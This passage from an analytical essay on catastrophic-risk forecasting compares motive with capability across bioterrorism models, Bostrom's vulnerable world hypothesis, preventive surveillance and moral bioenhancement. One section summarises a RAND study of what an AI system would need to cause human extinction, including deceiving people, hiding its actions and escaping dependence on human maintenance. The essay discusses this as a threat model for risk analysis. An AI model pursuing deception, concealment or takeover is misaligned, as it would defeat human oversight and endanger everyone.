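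The forecasters' answers about future trials are similarly ambiguous, since they fit both an explanation based on who has the ability and one based on motives. If 25 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, instead of about 5 per cent, the median risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half did, it would be 1.3 per cent. Ability could explain roughly these numbers if novices account for a third of the original 0.3 per cent and that third grows in proportion to their success. The risk would then be 0.7 per cent (5 × 0.1 + 0.2) in the first case and 1.2 per cent (10 × 0.1 + 0.2) in the second. But the forecasters might instead have thought that novices account for most of the risk and that the newly capable ones would be less inclined to attack.

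### What extinction would require of an AI system

In May 2025, RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the researchers set motives aside, asking only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and the mass release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out extinction by disease, and they thought the gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although it was unclear how much AI would contribute. In any of these cases, the AI system would need four things:

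- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The objective of causing extinction is on the list because killing nearly everyone is very different from killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an attacker would have to deliberately seek them out after the rest of society had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in these scenarios unless some actor intended it.

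RAND studied capability but concluded that motive is also a necessary condition. If that is right, halving the chance that a capable agent ever adopts extinction as a goal would halve the risk of extinction by the routes RAND studied. RAND did not estimate that chance.

The conclusion applies only to extinction, and permanent collapse or subjugation could take far fewer deaths. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organization, makes this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI system that had taken control in this way could later do what it liked with humanity. The general point is sound, although the example is a little misleading because the Dutch were surrendering to an army that had already invaded and could bomb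 more cities.

The Observatory nevertheless praises RAND for concentrating on capability. It argues that once AI is powerful enough to take control, the danger will exist either because the AI has the wrong aims or because a malicious person is using it. This assumes that there will always be a person or an AI with bad motives, which is reasonable if millions of people have access to the technology, but much less so if only a few closely supervised systems are capable of taking control.

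### Changing the motive assumption

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group will cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The paper gives separate numbers for ability and motive, so readers can vary one without changing the other. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, and the estimate excludes accidents.

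Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently make a suitable virus and avoid being stopped. He represents motive with a "radicalization rate", the share of capable people who would put at least a month of effort into such an attack in a given year. He sets it at 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million for those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. He assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. The resulting risk is 0.15 per cent per year.

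He then imagines AI systems that coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the risk to 1.05 per cent. The next table shows both figures if every radicalization rate is ten times lower or ten times higher.

| Radicalization rates | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 0.015% | 0.1% |
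| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Ten times higher | 1.5% | 10% |

If motives are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, the world with AI coaching is safer than he believes the present world to be, and if they are ten times more common, the present world is already more dangerous than his AI scenario. An error of that size in either direction is plausible, because his own range for biologists with doctorates runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. He says his results are so uncertain mainly because of uncertainty about this group's motives and about how deadly the worst epidemics could be. He expects the uncertainty about motives to be harder to reduce than the uncertainty about his other inputs.

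AI coaching multiplies the risk by about seven in every row. Forecasters who only want that multiplier therefore don't need an accurate estimate of motives, as long as motives stay the same. They do need one to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify expensive safeguards. Righetti values the additional deaths in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's safety framework. If motives were ten times rarer, the figure would be about $10 billion.

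Righetti's AI scenario changes motives as well as technology. He doubles the radicalization rate for everyone without a biology doctorate because, as a footnote explains, more people might attempt an attack if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances. Without this change, multiplying out his central values gives a fourfold increase in risk instead of a sevenfold one. About 40 per cent of the risk in the scenario therefore depends on a guess about how motives would respond to AI.

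### Why forecasters vary the technology

The next table sorts the estimates by what their authors changed and what they left alone.

| Estimate | Varies | Holds fixed | Never states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, conference survey | Natural or engineered disease | Nothing explicitly | How many actors are capable, and their motives |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, virus research | Accident rate | Misuse, at the same level as accidents | Who would misuse the research, and why |
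| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past violence | Number of deaths | Past technology and past motives | How many people could or would kill billions |
| Ord's table and the 2022 tournament | Type of danger | Nothing explicitly | How many actors are capable, and how likely each is to act |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 and 2026 | What AI can do, and safeguards | Nothing explicitly | Motives |
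| RAND | Means of killing | An intention to cause extinction | How likely that intention is |
| Righetti | Ability, and to a lesser extent motives | Chance of an epidemic after an attack, in the scenario above | The risk from accidents |

Forecasters have good practical reasons to build their scenarios around technology. Anyone can check whether and when an AI reached a given score on a virology test. No comparable test exists for the number of biologists who would like to cause an epidemic, and a survey could not reliably detect a motive as rare as one in a million. The people who commission forecasts also tend to want advice about things they control. An AI company can add safeguards to its model, but it can do little about the number of fanatics.

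Policy writing often follows the same pattern, treating intent as already present and technology as what changes. FAS (2026), a briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI-assisted cyberattacks as "pairing existing malicious intent with enhanced capability".

But a study that varies only one factor cannot show that the other matters less. Worlds C and D differed only in access, so comparing them could not show that motives are unimportant either. Suppose that half of the 0.3 per cent baseline in the 2025 study came from accidents and half from attacks, in line with Gryphon's judgement about virus research. A tenfold increase in the number of capable people who want to attack would raise the total to about 1.65 per cent, slightly more than the 1.5 per cent that the experts expected if AI matched a top team of virologists. Such an increase may not be plausible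 by 2028. If it isn't, technology would still explain most of the change in risk over those years, but that conclusion would need evidence about motives.

A survey that Righetti used asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters about motives directly. They put the yearly rate of attempts to cause an epidemic at roughly 1 to 100 per million for biologists with doctorates, and at 0.01 to 100 per million for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Righetti suspects that some of them misunderstood the question. At the top rate, the 22,000 or so biologists he considers capable would make about two attempts a year and cause an epidemic roughly every two years, which has not been happening.

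## How much risk a change in motives would remove

Bostrom calls lowering risk by changing people's motives "preference modification". He thinks that changing the minds of half the people who would destroy civilization, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would usually reduce the risk of deliberate destruction by much less than half. He estimates that it would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk, the danger from weapons that are both devastating and easy to use.

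### Where the 5 to 10 per cent comes from

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a future technology. If the technology let an average person kill a million people, it might take more than a thousand attackers, but if it let each person kill a billion, one or two might be enough. He suggests treating each tenfold step in destructiveness as roughly equally likely.

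He does not spell out the calculation. Suppose N people would use the technology to destroy, and devastation requires D of them. In a Type-1 case, these N people are enough by definition, so D is at most N. Halving N then prevents devastation only if D is more than N/2. A factor of two is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If D is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering the k orders of magnitude up to N, halving N removes about 0.3/k of the risk. The table gives the share removed by this and larger cuts.

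| Cut in the number of destroyers | D within 1 order | 3 orders | 4 orders | 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 30% | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Ten times fewer | 100% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 100 times fewer | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 times fewer | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the same assumption about research problems such as building an economical fusion reactor. If nobody knows even roughly how much work a problem needs, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for whether a problem is this uncertain is that no tenfold range should seem more than 30 per cent likely to contain the amount of work needed. A probability spread evenly across orders of magnitude must cover at least 3.3 of them to pass,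 so halving the residual would remove at most 9 per cent of the risk.

The size of the residual also limits the range of D, which cannot be less than one. With Bostrom's figure of about 8,000 people, D is between 1 and 8,000, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude, and halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk. The same percentage cut removes more of the risk when the motive is rarer. If the true rate is one in a billion, there are only eight such people, and halving their number removes a third of the risk.

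The even spread is a guess. Bostrom points out that for some Type-1 technologies one willing person would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so cutting the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000, or even to ten, would not prevent it. If half of all Type-1 vulnerabilities were like this and the rest followed the even spread, the 8 per cent would fall to 4 per cent.

Taking his levels of destructiveness literally gives a stranger result. Devastation would take about 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, 120 if each killed ten million, 12 at a hundred million, two at a billion, and one if a single attacker could kill everyone alive. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent devastation at any of these levels. Halving it from 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent it only at the first, removing a fifth of the risk.

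### When halving motives would halve the risk

In Sotos's model, if every trigger is deliberate, halving the number of people with destructive motives halves λ, the expected number of triggers. How much this reduces the risk depends on the initial value of λ.

| λ | Risk | Risk after halving | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
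| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost none |
| Average if all five are equally likely | 55% | 49% | 11% |

The bottom row is close to Bostrom's figure, so the two models agree. Someone who has no idea how large λ is should expect a modest benefit from halving it, and about four-fifths of that benefit comes from the possibility that λ is around one.

Type-1 vulnerabilities have a high λ by definition, so Bostrom's argument has little bearing on technologies that are dangerous but fall short of Type-1. Righetti, for example, estimated the risk of epidemics caused by lone attackers and very small groups at 0.15 per cent per year. If that stayed constant, the risk over a century would be about 14 per cent. Halving the radicalization rates in his estimate would reduce it to about 7 per cent, but would not reduce any risk from accidents.

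Even when λ is large, having fewer destroyers would usually delay devastation. Suppose a new technology would lead to devastation after a median of five years, and halving the residual doubles that to ten. Devastation within a century is almost certain either way. But if a defence arrived after eight years, halving the residual would cut the risk before then from 67 per cent to 43. Ćirković replies to Bostrom along these lines, arguing that a smaller residual would be immensely helpful in "buying a little time" even if it never reached zero.

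These figures apply equally to technology, because halving the number of capable actors (E) reduces risk by the same amount as halving the chance that each one acts (P). A licensing scheme that shut out half of the world's potential attackers would also remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. Bostrom's argument shows that halving either factor is rarely enough. Anyone who ranks motives below technology also has to show that technological measures can achieve much larger cuts.

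### The extreme few and the ordinary many

Type-1 risk depends on the number of people at the extreme. If a worldwide campaign made everybody twice as generous except the 8,000 people in the residual, the average person would be much better, but there would still be 8,000 willing attackers. A campaign that reformed 7,200 of those 8,000 and reached nobody else would hardly change average morality, but it would remove about a quarter of the risk.

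The average could matter if whatever changed it also moved the extremes. Suppose destructiveness follows a bell curve and the residual is the most destructive one person in a million. Shifting the whole curve down by a tenth of a standard deviation would shrink the residual by about 40 per cent. But if the same change also made people slightly more varied, widening the curve by 5 per cent, the residual would end up nearly twice its original size. Nobody knows whether such rare motives lie on a curve like this, since a delusion or a private grievance may have little to do with how kind a society is on average. Bostrom sees a more indirect benefit in that slightly more benevolent people might cooperate better and support stronger institutions.

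In a Type-2b case, billions of small harmful acts add up to a disaster, so the risk depends on the motives of ordinary people. Removing all 8,000 extremists would make no difference if the disaster required half of humanity to take part. In Bostrom's example, a saving of 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity to take the harmful action. He then imagines people becoming so much more altruistic that it would take a saving of 2 per cent. Even this dramatic change would prevent disaster only if the action saved people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. If it saved them 5 per cent, half of humanity would still take part.

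Bostrom does not say how likely different sizes of saving are. If the saving were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 per cent of income, the doubling would prevent about 15 per cent of the disasters. He thinks even that much altruism would be hard to achieve, because advertisers, religions, social movements and schools already compete to influence what people want. A much smaller change would be enough if the world were close to the tipping point. For example, if 52 per cent of people would take the harmful action, persuading another 3 per cent of humanity to refrain would prevent the disaster.

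Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, where a few powerful states have an incentive to use devastating weapons. Suppose two states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a civilization-ending war. The risk over 50 years is 39 per cent. If both states became ten times less likely to start one, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. If only one of them changed, the risk would be 24 per cent, or lower if the other state felt less threatened and became less dangerous too.

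Bostrom thinks making a few states more peaceable would be difficult, but easier than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. However, changing only the leaders' motives may not be enough, because other people may also be able to launch nuclear weapons. He cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

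### Screening the people with access

An employer can also change the motives found among capable people by choosing whom to hire, without changing anybody's mind. Sotos counted roughly 180,000 regular authors on genetic techniques. If one in a million specialists in a group that size would use their skills to destroy civilization, the expected number of dangerous specialists is 0.18, and there is an 84 per cent chance that there are none. A test that correctly classified 99 per cent of dangerous people and 99 per cent of harmless ones would flag about 1,800 specialists, of whom only about 1 in 10,000 would be dangerous.

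The test's value depends on what happens to the 1,800 specialists it flags. Bostrom imagines a government so frightened that it imprisons anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The flagged specialists would each have about a 0.01 per cent chance, a hundred times too low for imprisonment even under that policy. He also mentions a milder policy that would only keep weak suspects away from dangerous equipment and materials. Moving the flagged 1 per cent of the profession to other work would be unfair to nearly all of them, but it would reduce the expected number of dangerous specialists in the profession from 0.18 to 0.0018. If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, only about 18 people would fail both, and each would have nearly a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

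Such a test would be very hard to validate. Researchers could check that it cleared 99 per cent of harmless people by trying it on a few thousand ordinary biologists, but to check that it caught 99 per cent of would-be destroyers, they would need hundreds of known ones.

Bostrom recommends screening mainly for the first few years of a dangerous technology, when only experts in a particular type of laboratory can use it. If there were 500 of them, the same test would flag about five, few enough to investigate individually. But if one person in a million were a destroyer, the chance of finding any among the 500 would be only 0.05 per cent, so screening would remove almost no risk. It would remove far more if people with destructive aims sought out those jobs. If one applicant in 1,000 had such aims, the chance of hiring at least one among 500 would be 39 per cent, and the test would reduce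 it to about 0.5 per cent.

This protection would end once the technology became easy to use. Five million people outside the laboratories would include five destroyers on average, however carefully the laboratories chose their staff. Bostrom values the delay because it gives time to prepare other countermeasures. He also sees two weaknesses in the existing checks, which have become more important since the anthrax letters of 2001. An attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks focus on access to dangerous organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

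### Limiting access and improving defences

Restrictions on access can reduce the number of potential attackers by far more than half. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for making it. If measures like this left only one potential attacker in a hundred with access, 8,000 destroyers would become 80, and about half of the Type-1 risk would disappear. A campaign against extremism would have to reform 99 per cent of the residual to achieve the same reduction. But restrictions are useless if everything an attacker needs is already available everywhere, as in the easy nukes scenario.

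Defence reduces risk by raising D, the number of attackers needed to cause devastation. If better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks cut the deaths from each attack tenfold, devastation would take ten times as many attackers. That would remove as much risk as a tenfold cut in the number of destroyers, which is about a quarter of the risk if there are 8,000 destroyers.

Sotos doubts that defence will keep up. He points out that if a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization could be exposed for a million years. He suggests comparing the time needed to develop a defence with the time until the risk of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent. In his model, the latter is about a seventieth of the median lifetime.

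The effects of separate measures multiply, so changing motives can become more useful after other measures have worked. At a λ of 20, halving destructive motives would have no noticeable effect on the risk. If limits on access and better defences first reduced λ to 0.2, the risk would be 18 per cent, and halving destructive motives would then cut it to 9.5 per cent. Bostrom says that preference modification could usefully supplement other measures, although he expects it to be difficult and to give only very partial protection on its own.

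### Preventive policing and its critics

For Type-1 risk, Bostrom sees preventive policing as the more general solution. Police who could watch an attack being prepared could stop it without changing anyone's motives, even if the attacker did not fear punishment and the materials were available to everyone. Sotos similarly writes that it is unknown whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring P to zero.

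Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and flags anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He argues that at least the capacity for such surveillance might have to exist before a dangerous discovery is made, because building it would take many years and a blogger might turn a newly published result into a simple recipe for mass destruction within days.

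The policing would need to be almost perfect. Stopping 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers would leave 80, as many as the hundredfold cut in access would leave. If a single attack were enough to cause devastation, police would have to stop all 8,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, their chance of missing each attacker could be no more than about 1 in 76,000. False alarms would also be a problem. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have to check about 22 million innocent people every day.

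Every country would also have to take part, because one that refused, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, could become a haven for attackers. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers would require strong global governance as well as policing. Surveillance would do less to prevent war between states and might make it worse. He observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that controlled their populations enough to tax and conscript them.

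The most obvious objection is that such a system could produce a tyranny. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a forum essay whose author admits to having little confidence in the details, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so if surveillance lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by six, it would increase existential risk.

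Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. Another forum essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, treats his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", but a reader rightly objects that he discusses these dangers himself. Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he does not decide whether it outweighs the reasons against doing so. To limit abuse, he suggests a system that works only with the consent of several independent bodies. He also thinks it might be prudent to start with smaller steps, such as background checks and better tracking of laboratory equipment.

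Ćirković worries that more policing could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that gradually became totalitarian could create more people like her, and their attacks could seem to justify more surveillance.

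A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and the effect would have to be very large to cancel out very good policing. If the police stopped 99 per cent of attackers, oppression would have to create a hundred times as many for the same number to get through as before. If the police stopped only half, oppression would only have to double the number of attackers. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against surveillance that is oppressive but not very effective, and a government building a surveillance system would probably go through that stage first.

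## Objections to treating values as something that can be set

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would remove much risk, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think civilization may not survive without such a change. Since 2008 they have argued that scientists should look for ways to improve people's moral dispositions with drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means, an approach they call moral bioenhancement. They want moral education to continue but doubt it will be enough.

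### The case for changing people

Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend their argument against the philosopher John Harris. It has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress gives more and more people the power to cause such harm. A few states acquired the means to destroy the world around the middle of the last century, and perhaps millions of people will acquire it in this one.
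3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to use that power, a huge population is bound to include some of them, unless moral enhancement is extensive.
4. Nobody yet knows how to enhance people's morality to that extent.
5. Until somebody does, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and speeding it up makes the danger greater.

Harris objected most strongly to the first step. Persson and Savulescu replied that any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but hardly any driver will get the chance to save as many. Harris pointed out that a good person could save the world just as quickly by killing someone about to destroy it. But that rescue would last only until the next threat, whereas the destruction would be permanent. Persson and Savulescu are right about this, and it explains why millions of good people do not offset the danger from one person who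 would destroy the world.

Persson and Savulescu rely on history to argue that biomedical means are necessary, which the five steps do not show. They think people have improved morally far less than technology has in the 2,500 years since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. People can learn to use an engineer's new machine in a few weeks, but good people mostly cannot pass on their character.

Some of Persson and Savulescu's own evidence suggests that older methods have achieved a lot. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calculated that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of people as the wars of a typical tribal society, they would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million, a twentyfold difference that arose without drugs. Anthropologists dispute how typical the tribal figures are, and deaths in war are weak evidence of how many people would want to kill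 everyone. Persson and Savulescu also answer that one outbreak of violence could now end all life, so fewer outbreaks may not make up for deadlier weapons.

*Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012), focuses more on climate change. Here it is ordinary voters who need to change, because they care too little about strangers and future generations to accept costly policies. Persson and Savulescu expect that a treatment would have to reach hundreds of millions of people, which might be enough to change election results. But if 500 million people chosen at random took the treatment, they would include only about 6 per cent of the people who would destroy civilization.

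Torres (2017) argued in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from some malicious agents while making others more dangerous, a complication that Persson and Savulescu had not considered. A treatment that increased sympathy might stop a school shooter who feels none, but it might further motivate a radical environmentalist who wants humanity gone for the sake of other animals, or a negative utilitarian who already finds the world's suffering unbearable.

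Moral treatment would also do little to prevent accidents. Torres had earlier suggested combining it with cognitive enhancement, because studies link general intelligence to fewer accidents. But if Persson and Savulescu are right, smarter people would also speed up dangerous science.

### What drugs have done to moral behaviour

The hormone oxytocin, which plays a part in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding, once looked like the most promising treatment. In a 2005 experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, "investors" decided how much money to give a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Investors given an oxytocin nasal spray handed over significantly more than those given a placebo.

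Other researchers could not reliably repeat this result. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2022 review, six studies had failed to replicate it by 2015. The senior author of the original experiment then helped plan a large replication, which reported in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

Another study measured trust by how far people left open an envelope containing confidential information about themselves, and reported one of the most powerful effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated the test twice, once with 95 people, and found no significant effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

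Some of the positive findings are small. In one study, 30 people judged emotions from photographs of 36 faces. On average, they got about 27 right after an oxytocin spray and about 26 after a placebo spray. Judging emotions is also different from caring about them. Persson and Savulescu themselves suggest that psychopaths may be skilful manipulators because they can imagine what other people feel.

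When oxytocin does have an effect, the effect may not be a moral improvement. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* describes a study in which oxytocin made women, but not men, less forgiving after unfair treatment. Persson and Savulescu report experiments by de Dreu and colleagues in which oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within a group but reduced cooperation with outsiders when this protected the group. A government leader who became more loyal to his own side and less willing to cooperate with a rival might be more likely to start a nuclear war.

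Drugs that affect serotonin, a brain chemical involved in mood, also have mixed results. In one study, people who took the antidepressant citalopram divided money more fairly with a partner. In another, people with reduced serotonin cooperated less, but only in the first round of testing. In a third, reducing serotonin made people more likely to reject unfair offers. Persson and Savulescu admit that antidepressants like citalopram might therefore make people easier to exploit.

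Persson and Savulescu mention that over 100 million women already use the combined contraceptive pill, which is associated with higher oxytocin levels, and that millions of people take antidepressants that act on serotonin. If these drugs greatly improved moral behaviour, researchers should be able to see the effect outside laboratory games.

Persson and Savulescu have better evidence that moral dispositions are partly biological. In a bargaining experiment, identical twins made and accepted very similar offers, while fraternal twins did not. They also argue that women are generally more altruistic and less violent than men, and suggest making men more like the least aggressive men. If men commit nine murders in ten, a treatment that reduced their murder rate to that of women would cut murders by 80 per cent, an effect no existing drug comes close to achieving. If the number of people who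 would destroy civilization fell by the same proportion, from 8,000 to 1,600, Type-1 risk would fall by about 18 per cent on Bostrom's assumptions.

Their clearest example of a drug that changes harmful behaviour is hormonal castration, which lowers the sex drive of paedophiles and so makes them less likely to offend. It also deprives them of sexual enjoyment. The wish to destroy the world has no single source comparable to the sex drive. A doomsday cult, a depressed teenager and a philosopher worried about suffering might all have it for different reasons.

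The evidence for training is also thin. Persson and Savulescu cite an experiment in which unscrambling sentences about helpfulness made people more likely to pick up objects someone had dropped. They accept that such effects are temporary, and many similar experiments have since failed to replicate. They expect more from raising children in an altruistic society, but testing this would take decades.

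Persson and Savulescu concede that moral bioenhancement is "practically impossible at present" and might not arrive in time. They claim only that it deserves research because the danger is so serious. That is a reasonable case for funding research, but it doesn't justify counting on a safer population. In 2012 they could plausibly blame the lack of results on the field being only a few years old. That explanation is weaker now that their leading candidate has done so badly in later tests.

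### People who would refuse

Even a safe and effective treatment would have to reach the people who need it, and somebody planning mass murder is unlikely to volunteer. Prindle Institute (2022) quotes Persson and Savulescu as writing that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need it are least likely to want it.

Torres has a different argument for an all-or-nothing policy, under which moral bioenhancement would be either compulsory or unavailable. A voluntary programme could be worse than none. Suppose 1,000 people would destroy the world, some out of hatred and some out of compassion. The treatment reforms 90 per cent of the hateful people who take it, but doubles the number of compassionate destroyers by increasing other people's distress at suffering. If the programme is voluntary, everyone inclined to extreme compassion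 takes the treatment but no hateful person does, so the total number of destroyers rises.

| Destroyers at the start | No programme | Voluntary programme | Compulsory programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 hateful, 100 compassionate | 1,000 | 1,100 | 290 |
| 500 hateful, 500 compassionate | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,050 |

In the first row, making the programme compulsory changes it from harmful to very useful. In the second row, even the compulsory programme does slightly more harm than good. The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can say whether a treatment that increased sympathy would be worth making compulsory.

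Compulsory programmes also miss some people. If 1 per cent of the population evaded treatment and would-be destroyers were ten times as likely to do so, 800 of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's residual would remain untreated. Even if the treatment always worked, treating the other 7,200 would remove only about a quarter of Type-1 risk.

Persson and Savulescu suggest treating some children, because influencing a developing character is probably easier than changing an established one. This would be slow. Suppose every newborn received a perfect treatment from today, and all attackers were between 20 and 60 years old. The treatment would prevent no attacks for the first 20 years, and after 40 years half of people aged 20 to 60 would still be untreated. If the number of capable actors doubled every ten years, it would have grown 16-fold by then, so the annual risk of attack would have risen about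 eightfold.

BioEdge's *Protecting the world through moral bioenhancement* reports on an American bioethicist who thinks moral bioenhancement should be secret as well as compulsory. Earlier proposals included adding the treatment to the water supply, vaccines or the air conditioning in public buildings. People who don't know about a treatment can't refuse it, report its side effects, compare themselves with an untreated group or vote to stop it. If the treatment increased one kind of extremism, secrecy would make that hard to discover.

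A more practical policy would treat only people with access to the most dangerous technologies, perhaps as a condition of working in certain laboratories. But national leaders might refuse treatment, because a drug that made a leader less willing to retaliate could also make a rival less afraid to attack.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection is moral. He thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that doing right is worthless without the "freedom to fall". If a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would deserve no credit for behaving well.

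Persson and Savulescu answer that a treated person would be like someone who is naturally kind. Such a person finds murder unthinkable, but still acts for reasons and is no less free than someone who struggles with violent impulses. Treatment might even make people freer by helping them resist urges they wish they didn't have.

They also borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, you think a decision over and choose to do the right thing, unaware that a mechanism in your brain would have forced that choice if you had been about to choose wrongly. You could not have chosen wrongly, but the mechanism never did anything, so you seem to deserve as much credit as anybody else. If so, a person can deserve moral praise without being free to choose wrongly.

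The example answers Harris's claim about praise well, but people also value not being under somebody else's control. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only when somebody was about to act immorally. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people might be unfree even if the machine never stopped them, because freedom means not being subject to another's power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Sparrow's objection is strongest against a machine that somebody could reprogram at any time. It is harder to apply to a one-time treatment that leaves people to make their own decisions afterwards, although someone still has to choose what the treatment does.

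Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, describe threats to freedom as existential risks in themselves and warn against a "survival at any cost bias". This stretches the term a long way. A permanent loss of the ability to choose different values might destroy humanity's future, but a compulsory drug that slightly reduced aggression would not.

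The number of innocent people who would be treated is a better reason to worry about freedom. If 8,000 people would destroy civilization, a worldwide programme would treat about a million people for each of them. Few people would miss the freedom to commit mass murder, but a real drug would probably affect much more than that.

### Which values are safe?

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Harris doubts that any treatment could be precise enough to strengthen only these, because some of the traits that lead to wickedness are also necessary for virtue. Anger, for example, can lead to murder or to a protest against injustice. He also fears that moral bioenhancement might weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu reply that weakening family ties would be welcome where those ties cause nepotism, and that a sense of justice should keep anger in proportion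 to the offence.

Setting values precisely would not help if the chosen values were dangerous. Persson and Savulescu define "Ultimate Harm" as making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Preventing it is good only if life is worthwhile, which they say they assume because most people would agree. They also accept that killing can benefit a person whose life is worse than not existing. Some negative utilitarians think no amount of happiness can make up for terrible suffering, so they conclude that preventing extinction would be bad.

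More sympathy would not settle this disagreement. Persson and Savulescu also want people to feel the suffering of large numbers of people more strongly, care more about the distant future and feel more responsible for harm they fail to prevent. Each of these changes could give someone who already thought that most lives contained too much suffering another reason to end humanity.

Very few people reason this way, and Rakić and Ćirković offer a safeguard against those who do. They propose that moral enhancement should increase both long-term thinking and respect for other people's autonomy. Someone who strongly respected autonomy would not kill eight billion people without their consent, however bad he thought their lives were.

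Rakić and Ćirković hope that such treatment would produce "post-persons" with a higher moral status than present-day humans. The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that these beings might sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, as humans sacrifice monkeys in medical research. Rakić and Ćirković reply that morally superior beings would feel a duty not to harm the people who made their existence possible. This reply assumes that the treatment has worked, and it doesn't address a treatment that makes people feel morally superior without making them better.

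Almost everyone could accept a narrow aim that would reduce the risk of extinction, such as making people unwilling to kill billions, even if they disagreed about taxes, religion and animals. But researchers do not know how to produce that unwillingness without changing anything else about people.

### Who would choose the values

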